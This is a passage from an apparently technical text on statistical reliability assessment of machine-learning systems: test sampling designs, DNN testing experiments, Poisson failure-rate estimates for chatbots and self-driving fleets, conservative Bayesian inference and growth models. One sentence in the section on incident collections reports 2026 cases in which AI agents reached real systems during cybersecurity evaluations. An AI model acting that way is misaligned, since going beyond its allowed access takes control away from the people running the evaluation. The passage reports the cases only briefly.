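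The company does not know the failure probabilities in advance, so it must guess them or run a small pilot. A poor guess makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, as long as every stratum gets some tests. If a stratum gets only a few tests, such as 20, and shows no failures, its estimated variance is zero, and a careless calculation will wrongly treat its failure probability as known.

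### When the profile is wrong

*Application of Software Reliability Modeling to Product Quality and Test Process* (1990), from Bell Labs, describes a large industrial system whose engineers based their testing on an operational profile. The system's reliability in beta test, a trial with outside users, still differed from what they had expected, and they attributed the difference to the profile.

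The possible size of such an error has a simple limit. Let P(x) be the real profile, Q(x) the test profile, and F(x) the probability of failure on demand x. If p is the failure probability in use and q the one that the tests estimate, then

p − q = Σ [P(x) − Q(x)] · F(x)

This difference is greatest when the system fails on every demand that is more common in use than in the tests, and passes all the others. It then equals the total probability that the tests put in the wrong place, which is called the total variation distance:

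D = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

The same argument works in the other direction, so the estimate can be wrong by up to D. Between companies A and B, the shares differ by 0.20, 0.05 and 0.15, which makes D 0.20. An estimate from company A's tests could therefore be wrong for company B by up to 20 percentage points. The actual gap is smaller, at 1.51 points, because no stratum fails every time. If the company can show that every stratum's failure probability lies between 0.2% and 10%, the limit shrinks to 0.20 × 9.8, or 1.96 points.

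Even a small D matters when the claimed failure probability is low. After 2,995 tests without a failure, the assessor can say with 95% confidence that the failure probability in use is below 0.1% plus D. If the profile's error, D, is 1%, the bound is 1.1%, and further tests from the same profile can reduce only the 0.1%.

Getting D down to 0.1% is also difficult. When an assessor sorts N logged demands into K categories to measure their frequencies, chance alone produces an average D of up to about ½√(K/N). With 100 categories and a million logged conversations, that is 0.5%, five times the limit she wants to demonstrate. She can avoid this error by drawing test conversations straight from the logs, because she then does not have to estimate the frequencies, but use may still change between the day of the logs and the period the claim covers.

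The limit assumes that the right answer to each demand stays the same. In *Iterative Assessment and Improvement of DNN Operational Accuracy*, Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2023) simulated a change in the right answers for a classifier of handwritten digits. After three rounds of normal use, they switched the labels 2 and 7, so that a picture of a 2 counted as a 7. Accuracy fell from 0.86 to 0.70, although the pictures did not have to change. The pre-release figure stayed at 0.861, and an automatic checker based on the network and its training data estimated accuracy at 0.868. Fresh labels for 500 of the round's 1,000 pictures gave an estimate of 0.713. Another automatic checker also detected the drop, but only because the researchers had given it a rule about which digits could appear on which form.

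### Testing some demands more often than they occur

Testers often want more failures than a faithful sample provides, so that developers have something to repair. Musa and Ackerman describe an early compromise called testing compression, in which testers avoid repeating cases that are unlikely to reveal anything new, so failures occur faster than they would in use. In their example, the compression factor is two, so they halve the failure rate measured in testing to predict the rate in the field.

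One factor for the whole system is a rough correction. Importance sampling corrects each test separately. If the tester draws demand x with probability Q(x) although it occurs in use with probability P(x), she gives the outcome a weight of P(x)/Q(x):

p ≈ (1/n) Σ F(xᵢ) · P(xᵢ) / Q(xᵢ)

So a demand that she tests ten times too often counts a tenth as much. On average, the weights cancel the distortion exactly, because Q(x) · P(x)/Q(x) = P(x).

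This weighting works only for demands that the tester could have drawn. Suppose that 0.5% of customers write to the chatbot in Welsh and that no test conversation is in Welsh. Q(x) is zero for those conversations, so they contribute nothing to the sum, whatever weights the others receive. The true failure probability could be half a percentage point above the estimate. Scaling up the English conversations to fill the gap would mean assuming that the chatbot handles Welsh equally well, which nobody has tested. The company has to either test some Welsh conversations or exclude Welsh from the claim. Zhao also points out that weighting cannot replace missing observations.

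Regions that the tester has barely sampled cause a milder form of the problem. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 tests carry half of the total weight, and the other 990 share the rest equally. The effective sample size, a common measure, is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is about 40, so the 1,000 tests are about as informative as 40 drawn directly from the profile.

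Unequal sampling is most useful when inputs are easy to collect but labels are hard to obtain. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a hospital that wants to check a classifier on scans of its own patients, where a correct label may require a biopsy. Suppose the hospital has 10,000 unlabelled scans and the classifier gets 100 of them wrong. Of these errors, 90 are among the 1,000 scans for which the classifier assigns the lowest probability to its own answer.

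If the hospital labels 200 randomly chosen scans, it should expect to find two errors and to estimate the failure probability with a standard error of 0.70 percentage points. If it labels 100 scans from the low-confidence group and 100 from the rest, it should expect to find about nine errors, and the standard error falls to 0.41 percentage points. Random sampling would need nearly 580 labels to reach the same standard error.

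The saving comes with a risk that one unlucky draw can nearly double the estimate when the true failure probability is 1%. Each error in the low-confidence group adds 0.1 percentage points to the estimate, because those 100 labels represent a tenth of the scans, while each error in the other group adds 0.9 points.

### Experiments with neural networks

Researchers tested several of these designs on image classifiers between 2019 and 2024. All the networks are small or old by current standards, but the results show when unequal sampling helps.

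Li and colleagues first divided inputs into three strata by confidence. The most confident 80% received only a fifth of the labels. On three classifiers of digits trained with correct labels, this cut the variance to between 20% and 38% of that from simple random sampling. The researchers then trained classifiers on data with the labels of two digits swapped. These classifiers made errors with high confidence, and the variance rose to about three or four times that of random sampling. Confidence was thus a poor guide when the system did not suit its new surroundings, which is when a buyer most needs an independent test.

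Their own method used the last hidden layer, the set of internal values from which a network calculates its answer. It chose a small sample in which those values were distributed much as in the full unlabelled set. It began with 30 random inputs and added five at a time, picking the best of 300 random groups at each step. Across 20 experiments on digits, photographs and steering angles, the variance of the estimate was between 38% and 71% of that from random sampling, so about half the labels gave the same precision. The benefit was smallest for the most accurate classifier, at 98.7%.

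Later tests cast doubt on that saving. Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021), in *Operation is the hardest teacher*, compared the method with random sampling on five combinations of network and dataset, using 200 labels and 30 repetitions. The method was clearly more precise on one combination and about equal or slightly worse on the other four. Small differences mean little with 30 repetitions, but a method that reliably halved the labelling should have been more precise than this.

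Their alternative, DeepEST, searches for failures while sampling. It picks the first input at random. It then draws 80% of inputs with a preference for those that seem more likely to cause failures, based on low confidence or distance from the training data, and the other 20% at random. An estimator reweights each result by the probability of having chosen that input.

DeepEST found many more failures than random sampling. On one digit classifier with 132 errors among 10,000 images, random sampling found fewer than three on average, while the version of DeepEST guided by confidence found 65. Across the five combinations, that version found 2.3 to 23.5 times as many failures as random sampling. The abstract's range of 5 to 30 times therefore does not hold for the two least accurate networks, where failures were easy to find anyway.

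Finding more failures did not by itself improve the estimates. The confidence-guided version was less precise than random sampling on all five combinations. A version that combined confidence with distance from the training data found fewer failures but was about 8 and 17 times as precise on the two digit classifiers. It was less precise than random sampling on two of the other three networks.

Random sampling can overestimate accuracy when failures are rare. For the most accurate classifier, 18 of 30 small samples contained no failures, which gave an estimated accuracy of 100% when the true accuracy was 99.05%. An assessor can avoid this mistake by reporting an upper bound on the failure probability, since even 50 tests without a failure rule out only failure probabilities above about 5.8%.

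In *DeepSample*, Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2024) ran a larger comparison of eight techniques on nine classifiers and two networks that predict steering angles. They trained the classifiers from scratch and kept most of the images for testing, because published networks are often less accurate on new data than advertised. Samples ranged from 50 to 800 labels.

Stratified random sampling was the most dependable choice for a precise estimate, ranking among the best three techniques in 22 of 24 comparisons. Plain random sampling did so in 12, which surprised the researchers, and DeepEST in none. These rankings exaggerate the differences, because only DeepEST and a two-stage method that combined strata with unequal sampling differed from the rest by a statistically significant amount. Both gave worse estimates. The two-stage method's estimates jumped whenever it sampled an input that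 the network had got wrong with high confidence, much as a single error in the hospital's second group would nearly double the estimate.

With 200 labels on the digit classifiers, random sampling found 15 failures on average, while stratified sampling and DeepEST, both guided by the classifiers' confidence, found 38 and 81. Stratified sampling, the safer design, thus kept part of DeepEST's advantage in finding failures. A team deciding whether to release a system would do best with stratified sampling, while one that plans to retrain it anyway may accept DeepEST's rougher estimate in return for more failures.

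None of these experiments comes close to demonstrating a failure probability below 1 in 1,000. The classifiers had error rates of about 1% to 43%, and even the largest of the main samples was too small to demonstrate that limit had there been no failures. Zhao (2026) proposes similar stratified and weighted designs for language-model services, with checks for coverage gaps and extreme weights, but presents them as a research programme and does not test them.

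### One demand, many wordings

A profile rarely lists every concrete input. It may have one entry for "dispute a late fee", although customers phrase that dispute in thousands of ways. A learned system may handle some phrasings correctly and fail on others. Similarly, two photographs that look identical to a person can receive different labels.

Zhao uses the term *local probabilistic robustness* for the probability that a system meets the requirement across the realistic versions of one demand. If K(x | d) is the share of customers with demand d who express it as x, the failure probability becomes

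p = Σ P(d) · Σ K(x | d) · F(x)

where the first sum runs over demands and the second over the versions of each demand.

Suppose that late-fee disputes make up 13% of conversations. Of these customers, 90% ask in plain English, 8% paste in text from their bill and 2% mix two languages. The chatbot never fails on the plain-English questions, but fails on 5% of the pasted ones and 20% of the mixed ones. Its failure probability for this demand is therefore 0.8%, which adds 0.104 percentage points to the total and alone exceeds a limit of 1 in 1,000. A tester who wrote one clear question for each entry in the profile would have seen no failures on late-fee disputes.

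The variation can be much larger. Zhao cites experiments by Sclar and colleagues in which LLaMA-2-13B, an older model from Meta, received prompts with a few worked examples. Its accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points between the best and worst prompt formats, even though the formats had the same meaning. To turn this gap into a failure probability, an assessor would also need to know how often users choose each format.

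This average over realistic versions differs from the worst case that researchers look for with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail.

Finding out how people vary their requests is the difficult part. Zhao suggests looking at how users edit their own questions, collecting natural alternatives from records, and asking people to phrase a given request themselves. Automatic measures of similarity are not enough, because "I was charged twice" and "I was not charged twice" are close in wording but need different answers. Paraphrases written by a language model may all keep the meaning but be tidier than anything customers type, which would give the tests a profile error within each demand. If the frequencies remain uncertain, the assessor can calculate the result for several plausible mixtures and report the worst.

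She needs none of this if she samples whole conversations from recent logs. Each wording then appears about as often as customers use it, so a separate penalty for sensitivity to wording would count the same failures twice.

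## Estimating a failure rate from a fixed version in use

A service already in use receives real inputs at their actual frequencies, so an assessor can estimate its failure rate without building a usage profile or sampling test inputs. She records how much one frozen version is used and when each failure occurs, then checks that the failure rate stayed constant. She then fits a Poisson model, which describes events that occur independently at a constant average rate. The resulting estimate is a guide to future use only while the version and the pattern of use stay the same.

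Exposure records are often less detailed than failure records. California requires companies that test self-driving cars on its roads to report their mileage and their disengagements, which are when a car leaves autonomous mode. These failures are dated, but mileage is reported by month, so *Planning Reliability Assurance Tests for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Lu and colleagues, 2023) divides each month's miles evenly among its days. This barely affects a monthly rate, but it would hide any link between failures and days of heavy driving.

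### The constant-rate model

If the failure rate is λ, the number of failures in an exposure of t averages λt, and the probability of exactly k failures is

P(k) = e^(−λt) · (λt)^k / k!

The estimate of λ is k/t. Only the total exposure matters, so 100 cars that drive 10,000 miles each provide as much information as 10 cars that drive 100,000 miles each, if all the cars have the same failure rate.

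Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, accept a closely related model for vehicles only as an approximation, because companies usually update their cars during road testing. They suggest the approximation may be justified if a simple safety subsystem can always bring the car to a safe stop, since this may keep the overall accident rate about the same while the learned parts change.

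An assessor can check whether the rate was constant. In an invented example, two frozen chatbots each have 80 failures in 40,000 conversations, or 2 per 1,000.

| Week | Conversations | Failures expected at a constant rate | Failures of chatbot A | Failures of chatbot B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 20 | 24 | 10 |
| 2 | 12,000 | 24 | 19 | 15 |
| 3 | 8,000 | 16 | 14 | 20 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 20 | 23 | 35 |

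For each week, she squares the difference between the actual and expected number of failures and divides by the expected number. The four results add up to 2.5 for chatbot A and 20.6 for chatbot B. A constant rate would give a sum above 7.8 only 5% of the time, so chatbot B's rate almost certainly changed. Its average of 2 failures per 1,000 is a poor estimate of next week's rate, because the latest weekly rate is 3.5.

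The Laplace test checks for a steady trend in the failure rate. If the rate is constant, failures spread evenly over the exposure, and their average position should be close to the midpoint, here the 20,000th conversation. With 80 failures, the average should be within about 2,500 conversations of that midpoint 95% of the time. For chatbot B, it is near the 25,400th conversation.

Failures can also cluster without any trend. To check, the assessor divides the sum by the number of weeks minus one. The result should be near 1 if failures don't cluster, and for chatbot A it is 0.85. Pan and colleagues similarly checked California disengagements from December 2017 to November 2019, after allowing for trends, and found ratios of about 2 for Waymo and 3 for Pony AI. They therefore multiplied the standard errors by the square root of the ratio, which raised Waymo's by about 40%. The wider interval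 better reflects the uncertainty but does not explain the clustering, which could come from a bad month or a change of routes.

For chatbot A, the assessor can report 2 failures per 1,000 conversations. The one-sided 95% upper bound is about 2.4 per 1,000, calculated as for sampled tests but with the Poisson formula.

### Exposure needed without failures

When there are no failures, the formula reduces to P(0) = e^(−λt). Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the exposure needed to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below λ:

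t = ln(20) / λ ≈ 3.0 / λ

In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car's death rate is no higher, its developer needs about 275 million miles without a death, which is ln(20) / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸). Kalra and Paddock (2016) reach the same figure in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, by treating each mile as a separate trial. They calculate that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

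That is the minimum, because it assumes no failures. Kalra and Paddock also calculate the mileage needed to support two more demanding claims, and do the same for injuries and crashes. All figures in the table use a 95% confidence level.

| Claim | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate is no higher than this, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
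| Rate is known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate is 20% lower than this, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The second row is so much higher because precision depends on the number of failures. With k failures, the relative error is about 1.96/√k. An estimate within 20% therefore requires 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the death rate of human drivers.

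A developer can also plan from the start to allow some failures. Zheng and colleagues define such a plan by the number of vehicles, the length of the test and the largest number of failures that still counts as a pass. They balance the *consumer's risk*, that an unreliable product passes, against the *producer's risk*, that a reliable one fails. A fleet with half the human death rate has a 22% chance of passing a test that allows no deaths, the same chance as the chatbot with half the permitted failure rate. Allowing up to ten deaths raises the fleet's chance to 77% and keeps the consumer's risk the same, but requires about 1.56 billion miles of testing.

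The website Driverless Future objects that RAND counted deaths when it should have counted fatal crashes, since one crash can kill several people for reasons unrelated to the driver. It cites 35,091 deaths in 32,166 fatal crashes. The objection is sound, because the Poisson model requires independent events and deaths in the same crash are not independent. But the effect on the result is small. Fatal crashes are about 8% less frequent than deaths, which raises the required distance from 275 million miles to about 300 million.

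The human figures are uncertain too. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that the true crash rate is 382 per 100 million miles, about twice the reported rate. A self-driving fleet that records every minor collision will therefore look worse than it should when compared with police reports. The human death rate also changes over time, and fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

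### Evidence from driverless fleets

Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015 and been in 11 crashes, two of which caused injuries. Human drivers average about one reported injury over that distance, so the record was far too short for a comparison.

By December 2024 the fleet, now called Waymo, had driven more than 50 million miles with no human driver. A study that month by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, reported on the website Live in the Future, compared insurance claims over 25.3 million of Waymo's miles with claims against human drivers. Property damage claims were 88% lower for Waymo, and bodily injury claims were 92% lower.

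A 92% reduction in injuries would be detectable over 25.3 million miles. At the national rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about 19 over that distance, and a reduction of that size would leave one or two. If there were two, the 95% upper bound on the expected number would be 6.3, still far below 19. The comparison is rough because a claim is not the same event as a reported injury. It also depends on how closely the human drivers' streets, hours and weather match the fleet's, which matters more here than the statistical error. Waymo also has an interest in the result.

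The evidence is much weaker for deaths. A fleet with the human death rate would have a 76% chance of driving 25.3 million miles without killing anyone, and a 58% chance of driving 50 million. Live in the Future puts Waymo's traffic at about 250,000 trips a week in January 2026. If the average trip were five miles, that would be 65 million miles a year, and 275 million miles would take just over four years. The software would almost certainly change in that time, so the total would cover a series of versions.

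### Why testing cannot demonstrate very low rates

Aircraft engineers often work to a limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. The formula then requires 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 342,000 years for one machine or 342 years for a thousand. Littlewood and Strigini drew attention to this problem in 1993, as did Butler and Finelli. In Zhao and colleagues' summary of the argument, some systems must be so reliable that no feasible amount of failure-free testing can give enough confidence in them on its own.

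Bayesian methods do not remove the difficulty. If an assessor begins by treating all failure rates as equally likely and then sees t hours without a failure, the probability of another s hours without one is

t / (t + s)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is only 50%. To get the chance of a failure in the next hour down to one in a billion, an assessor would need about a billion hours without a failure.

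The limit is less severe for widely used software. A language-model service with 100 million conversations a day would have 3 billion in a month. If none failed, that would be enough to bound the failure probability at one in a billion. The main difficulty would then be judging whether each of the 3 billion conversations failed.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

An assessor can reduce the mileage she needs if she has good reasons to trust the system before it goes on the road. But an ordinary prior covers every possible failure rate, and she may have no evidence for most of it.

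Zhao and colleagues ask an assessor for only two statements. The first is her confidence, θ, that the failure rate already meets an engineering goal, ε. The second is a lower limit on the failure rate of any car, since a tyre may burst on a motorway even if the software is perfect. Many priors fit these statements, and conservative Bayesian inference uses whichever gives the least confidence that the rate is no higher than p.

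If there have been no deaths, that prior has just two points. It puts probability θ at ε, the highest rate that meets the goal, and the rest just above p, the lowest rate that breaks the claim. After n miles without a death, the confidence in the claim is

θ · e^(−εn) / [θ · e^(−εn) + (1 − θ) · e^(−pn)]

Setting this to 0.95 and solving for n gives

n = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε)

Zhao and colleagues take the human death rate as p and a rate 100 times lower as ε. With 90% prior confidence that the car meets the goal of ε, the company needs 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's figure. With 10% confidence, it needs 476 million. The formula gives a lower figure than RAND's only if the prior confidence is above about one half.

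The saving therefore depends on how well the assessor can justify the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the evidence could come from verifying simple safety subsystems, from simulation, and from how often similar systems with similar checks proved to be safe. Such evidence would be hard to obtain for a car 100 times safer than a human driver. The method also cannot support a claim that the failure rate is below ε, however far the car drives, because the assessor has stated no belief about how the probability is spread below that level.

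A single death greatly increases the mileage required. For a limit of 4.12 deaths per billion miles and 90% prior confidence, the formula requires about 186 million miles with no deaths. With one death, Zhao and colleagues find that the requirement rises to 3.88 billion. If the assessor had instead treated all rates as equally likely, it would have risen only from about 730 million to 1.15 billion. The formula's requirement rises more because, after a death, the least favourable prior puts the 90% at the floor, one death in 10¹⁵ miles. A death would be almost impossible at that rate, so a single one removes most of the assessor's confidence that the car met the goal.

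The same method can show how far evidence carries over to a new city or a new version. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles in city A without a death, enough to support the claim there. If the company is certain that city B is no more dangerous, the car needs no further testing. If the company is 99% certain, the car needs about 19 million miles in city B, and if it is 80% certain, about 170 million. The last figure is more than the car needed in city A because the assessor had 90% confidence that the car met the goal there, but has only a weaker belief that city B is no worse than city A.

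A prior that is conservative for one calculation may not be conservative for another. The least favourable prior for the confidence in a limit differs from the one for the expected failure rate, and Zhao and colleagues show that using one in place of the other makes the result too optimistic.

### What operation does not supply

Real use provides realistic inputs without extra effort, including wordings and road conditions that a tester might never think of. But it doesn't provide an oracle to identify failures. Most failed conversations look like any others in the log, so someone has to search for them.

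Judging a safety system is harder still, because its actions change what happens next. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that either allows a car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. If it allows the manoeuvre, later records usually show whether that was safe. If it brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary. Reviewers must then reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, and their answer depends on how they model other drivers' reactions.

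The log should also record the type of each failure, because a missed danger is usually much worse than needless braking. In Salako and Muhammad's example, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions, with two unnecessary interventions and two missed dangers. A coarser log might record these only as four failures. Salako and Muhammad show that an assessor using such a log can reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion even when trying to be cautious.

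Exposure is not always known either. A company can count conversations on its own servers, but a developer usually cannot count conversations with a model that people download and run themselves. A researcher who sees only complaints cannot count the conversations in either case.

### Failures that nobody reports

Many companies learn about failures in their services only from user reports. Suppose that a chatbot has handled 1,000,000 conversations and nobody has reported a failure. If the company counts every conversation as a success, the formula gives an upper bound of ln(20)/1,000,000, or about 3 in 1,000,000.

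Now suppose that users report only 5% of failures. If the true failure rate is λ and users report a share r of failures, independently of one another, then reports arrive at a rate of rλ. The absence of reports therefore bounds rλ, and the bound on the true rate is

λ ≤ ln(20) / (r · t) = 3.0 / (0.05 × 1,000,000)

This is about 6 in 100,000, 20 times the first figure. Up to about 60 conversations could have failed without the company hearing of any.

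The bound depends entirely on r, the share of failures that customers report, which is hard to measure. Suppose reviewers checked conversations from an earlier version and found 40 failures, two of which customers had reported. That gives an estimate of 5% for r, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.6% to 17%. At the lower end, the bound on the failure rate is about 49 in 100,000.

The reporting share also varies with the kind of failure. Customers will complain more often about a bill that is too high than about one that is too low, and they may never notice some disclosures of private data. If nobody ever reports a particular kind of failure, r is zero and a lack of reports, however long it lasts, cannot bound the rate of that failure. Zhao therefore calls for a model of which outcomes people report, and the company would also need to review a random sample of conversations itself.

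### Incident collections without exposure

Nobody knows what share of failures collections of AI incidents include, or how much use produced those failures. Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, examined the AI Incident Database, which gathers cases mainly from news reports. They related 72 of the 126 incidents it then held to reliability, and 29 of those 72 involved deaths or injuries.

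Journalists are far more likely to cover a death than a wrong product recommendation, so these figures do not show that 40% of AI failures hurt someone. They also cannot give a failure rate, because the number of uses and the share of failures recorded are unknown. The 72 cases would amount to 72 per billion uses if the systems had been used a billion times, but only 0.72 per billion if they had been used 100 billion times. If the database had captured only one failure in 1,000, both rates would be 1,000 times too low. A rise in the number of incidents from one year to the next could likewise reflect more failures per use, more use or more press coverage.

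Counts alone can be misleading. In Pan and colleagues' California data, Waymo had 224 disengagements and Zoox, another developer, had 58. But Waymo had driven far more, so its rate was lower, at 0.083 per 1,000 miles against 0.593 for Zoox. These rates do not establish which car was safer, because disengagements are not crashes and companies may differ in when their drivers take over.

Pan and colleagues use incident reports only to classify causes. The reports include the 2026 cases in which AI agents reached real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. To estimate failure rates, they would need registries that also publish how many systems were deployed and how many hours those systems worked or tool calls they made.

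### Drift in an unchanged system

The failure rate of a frozen version can change when the mix of demands changes. For example, if a price rise prompts many customers to switch plans, the resulting disputes might raise a chatbot's failure rate from 2 to 4 per 1,000 conversations.

A running average is slow to reveal a doubled failure rate. After a year at 1,000 conversations a day, the chatbot would have about 730 failures. Nine days at the doubled rate would add only 18 more than usual, which is less than the normal variation in the yearly total. Testing each day separately would raise frequent false alarms, about one every 20 days if each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm.

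Sequential methods accumulate the recent evidence. A common one, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, keeps a score S that rises when failures are more consistent with a higher rate than with the normal one. To detect a change from 2 to 4 failures a day, the assessor updates the score after each day with y failures:

S = max(0, S + y · ln(2) − 2)

At the normal failure rate, the score falls by about 0.6 a day on average and keeps returning to zero. At double that rate, it rises by about 0.8 a day. If she sets the alarm at 6.9, she will get at most one false alarm per 1,000 days on average and will detect a doubling after about nine days. The calculation assumes that failures are independent, so a single outage that spoils many conversations could set off the alarm.

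The delay depends mainly on how many failures occur. At the doubled rate, about 36 failures occur in nine days. Detecting that a self-driving fleet's death rate is twice that of human drivers with a similar monitor would require about 36 deaths, which would take about 1.6 billion miles. Monitoring reported injuries instead would take about 23 million miles, so a fleet operator has to track more frequent events and justify the assumption that deaths rise with them.

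Operators can also monitor signals that do not need an oracle, and Pan and colleagues suggest tracking changes in the inputs, in how often a model declines to answer, and in how often people override it. These signals can give earlier warnings. However, inputs may change without causing failures, and the right answers may change while the inputs look the same, as in the experiment with swapped digit labels.

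An alarm can occur even when the service has not become worse. If the company adds a prominent button for reporting problems and r rises from 5% to 10%, reports will double even if the failure rate stays the same. The assessor should first check whether the reporting process or the oracle has changed. If neither has, she should start a new count and stop using exposure from before the failure rate changed to support claims about the current rate.

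## Fitting a growth model to a system that is retrained

Developers often change a learned system before a long test can finish, so an assessor who starts over after every change may never gather enough evidence. A reliability growth model lets her use failure data from earlier versions. It assumes that repairs lower the failure rate in a regular way, so a curve fitted to past failures can estimate the current version's failure rate and forecast those of later versions. Engineers devised these models for programs in which a programmer finds a fault and corrects it. Retraining can change all of a network's weights at once, so the failure rate may not fall in the regular way the models assume.

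### Three models of repair

In the Jelinski–Moranda model of equal faults and perfect repairs, a program that starts with N faults, each with failure rate φ, has this failure rate before the i-th failure:

λᵢ = φ · (N − i + 1)

With 100 faults and φ at 0.01 per hour, the program starts with a failure rate of one per hour. The rate drops to 0.99 after the first repair and to 0.10 after the ninetieth.

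The Goel–Okumoto model treats failures as a Poisson process whose rate falls smoothly with time. Malaiya (2020), in *Software Reliability Growth*, derives it from the assumption that testers find faults at a rate proportional to the number that remain, and that debugging adds no new ones. If b is the detection rate per fault, the expected number of failures by time t and the failure rate at that time are

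μ(t) = N · (1 − e^(−bt))

λ(t) = N · b · e^(−bt)

With 100 faults and a detection rate of 0.01 per hour, the failure rate is 0.135 per hour after 200 hours, when about 14 faults remain. After 400 hours, it is 0.018 per hour, and about two faults remain.

The Musa–Okumoto model doesn't need a total number of faults. Each failure, with the repair that follows it, lowers the rate by a fixed proportion, so the rate after an expected μ failures is λ₀ · e^(−θμ), where λ₀ is the starting rate and θ sets the speed of improvement. In terms of time, this gives

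μ(t) = (1/θ) · ln(1 + λ₀θt)

λ(t) = λ₀ / (1 + λ₀θt)

Early repairs therefore lower the rate much more than late ones, which is consistent with Adams's finding that a few faults cause most failures. If λ₀ is 1 per hour and θ is 0.032, the rate after 200 hours is again 0.135, but after 400 hours it is 0.073, four times the Goel–Okumoto figure. Two models can therefore agree at the start and at 200 hours but give very different forecasts for 400 hours.

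### Fitting by maximum likelihood

Maximum likelihood chooses the parameters that make the observed failures most probable. For a Poisson process with failures at times t₁ to tₙ, observed until time T, the quantity to maximise is

L = λ(t₁) · λ(t₂) · … · λ(tₙ) · e^(−μ(T))

The rates in the product account for the failures that happened, and the last factor accounts for the absence of others. For the Goel–Okumoto model, the best values satisfy

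N = n / (1 − e^(−bT))

1/b = t̄ + T / (e^(bT) − 1)

where t̄ is the average failure time. The second equation has a positive solution for b only if t̄ is less than T/2, that is, if failures came mostly in the first half of the period. Otherwise the data show no growth, and the estimated number of faults runs off to infinity. This is the same comparison with the midpoint that the Laplace test uses.

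The assessor fits the Jelinski–Moranda model to the gaps between failures, x₁ to xₙ, by estimating N, the initial number of faults, and φ, the failure rate each fault contributes. For any assumed N, the maximum-likelihood φ is n / Σ(N − i + 1)xᵢ, so the assessor can try successive whole numbers for N and keep the pair with the highest likelihood.

Malaiya gives hourly counts for 104 failures over 12 hours of testing. There were 27 failures in the first hour and only one in the tenth, but four and seven in the last two. The goal is one failure per hour. Maximum likelihood, adapted to hourly counts, gives the following results.

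| Model | Rate after 12 hours | Total testing needed to reach 1 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Goel–Okumoto (114 faults) | 2.1 per hour | 15.6 hours |
| Musa–Okumoto | 3.2 per hour | 41 hours |

Depending on the model, a manager would plan for less than four more hours of testing or for 29. The data are about 12 times as probable under the best-fitting Musa–Okumoto curve as under the other model's best fit, but both curves are below the observed average of four failures an hour over the last three hours.

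Malaiya's own Goel–Okumoto fit gives 15.7 hours and estimates a total of 101 faults, fewer than the failures already seen. He advises treating the 15.7 hours as a minimum, because this model tends to estimate too few faults and too high a detection rate. When he compared models on data from many projects, Musa–Okumoto was the most accurate, although it too tended to underestimate the final number of defects. He also warns that the model that best fits early data may not predict best.

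### Failures that repair does not remove

In all three models the failure rate approaches zero if testing and repair continue for long enough. But a learned system may keep producing failures that such repair cannot remove. For example, a photograph may be too blurred to classify, or a customer's question may omit a fact needed to answer it.

Bastani and Chen (1990), in *Assessment of the reliability of AI programs*, argued that conventional growth models need changing for this reason. They attributed some failures to "intrinsic faults", such as the limitations of the heuristics (rules of thumb) that AI programs of the time used to search for solutions. Chen, Bastani and Tsao (1995), in *On the Reliability of AI Planning Software in Real-Time Applications*, applied the idea to programs that must plan and carry out a response before a deadline. Such a program can fail without any bugs, for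 example if its search takes too long.

The simplest way to represent intrinsic failures is to add a constant, c, to the failure rate:

λ(t) = N · b · e^(−bt) + c

In the table, c is 0.05 per hour and the other figures are those of the earlier example.

| Hours of testing | Goel–Okumoto | Goel–Okumoto with a constant | Musa–Okumoto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.050 | 1.000 |
| 200 | 0.135 | 0.185 | 0.135 |
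| 400 | 0.018 | 0.068 | 0.073 |
| 1,600 | less than 0.001 | 0.050 | 0.019 |

A team that needs a failure rate of 0.03 would expect to reach it after 351 hours under the plain Goel–Okumoto model, but never under the model with the constant.

The constant is hard to detect early, when repairable faults cause most failures. But between 400 and 500 hours, the plain model predicts about one failure and the model with the constant predicts about six. Even then, an assessor might confuse a constant with the slow decline of the Musa–Okumoto curve, because the two rates are almost equal at 400 hours and differ clearly only much later.

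Whether an error is irreducible also depends on what the developers are willing to change. More training on similar pictures will not correct errors caused by blurred photographs, but a better camera might prevent them.

### Retraining does not remove one fault at a time

The Jelinski–Moranda and Goel–Okumoto models need a finite set of separate faults. In a hand-written billing program, a programmer can find the line that miscalculates a mid-month change of plan and correct it without changing the rest. A trained chatbot has no line that a developer could correct in this way. An assessor can group its failures by subject, but she chooses the groups, and one round of retraining may change the chatbot's behaviour in all of them. The curve may still fit the data, but the N in the formula does not count anything that developers could find and remove.

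The timing of repairs also differs. Developers usually collect many failures before retraining, so the failure rate stays constant for weeks and then changes in a single step. The assessor can estimate a separate rate for each version and look for a trend, but that requires many failures per version. With 40 failures, the 95% margin of error is about 31% of the estimated rate, which would easily hide a 10% improvement.

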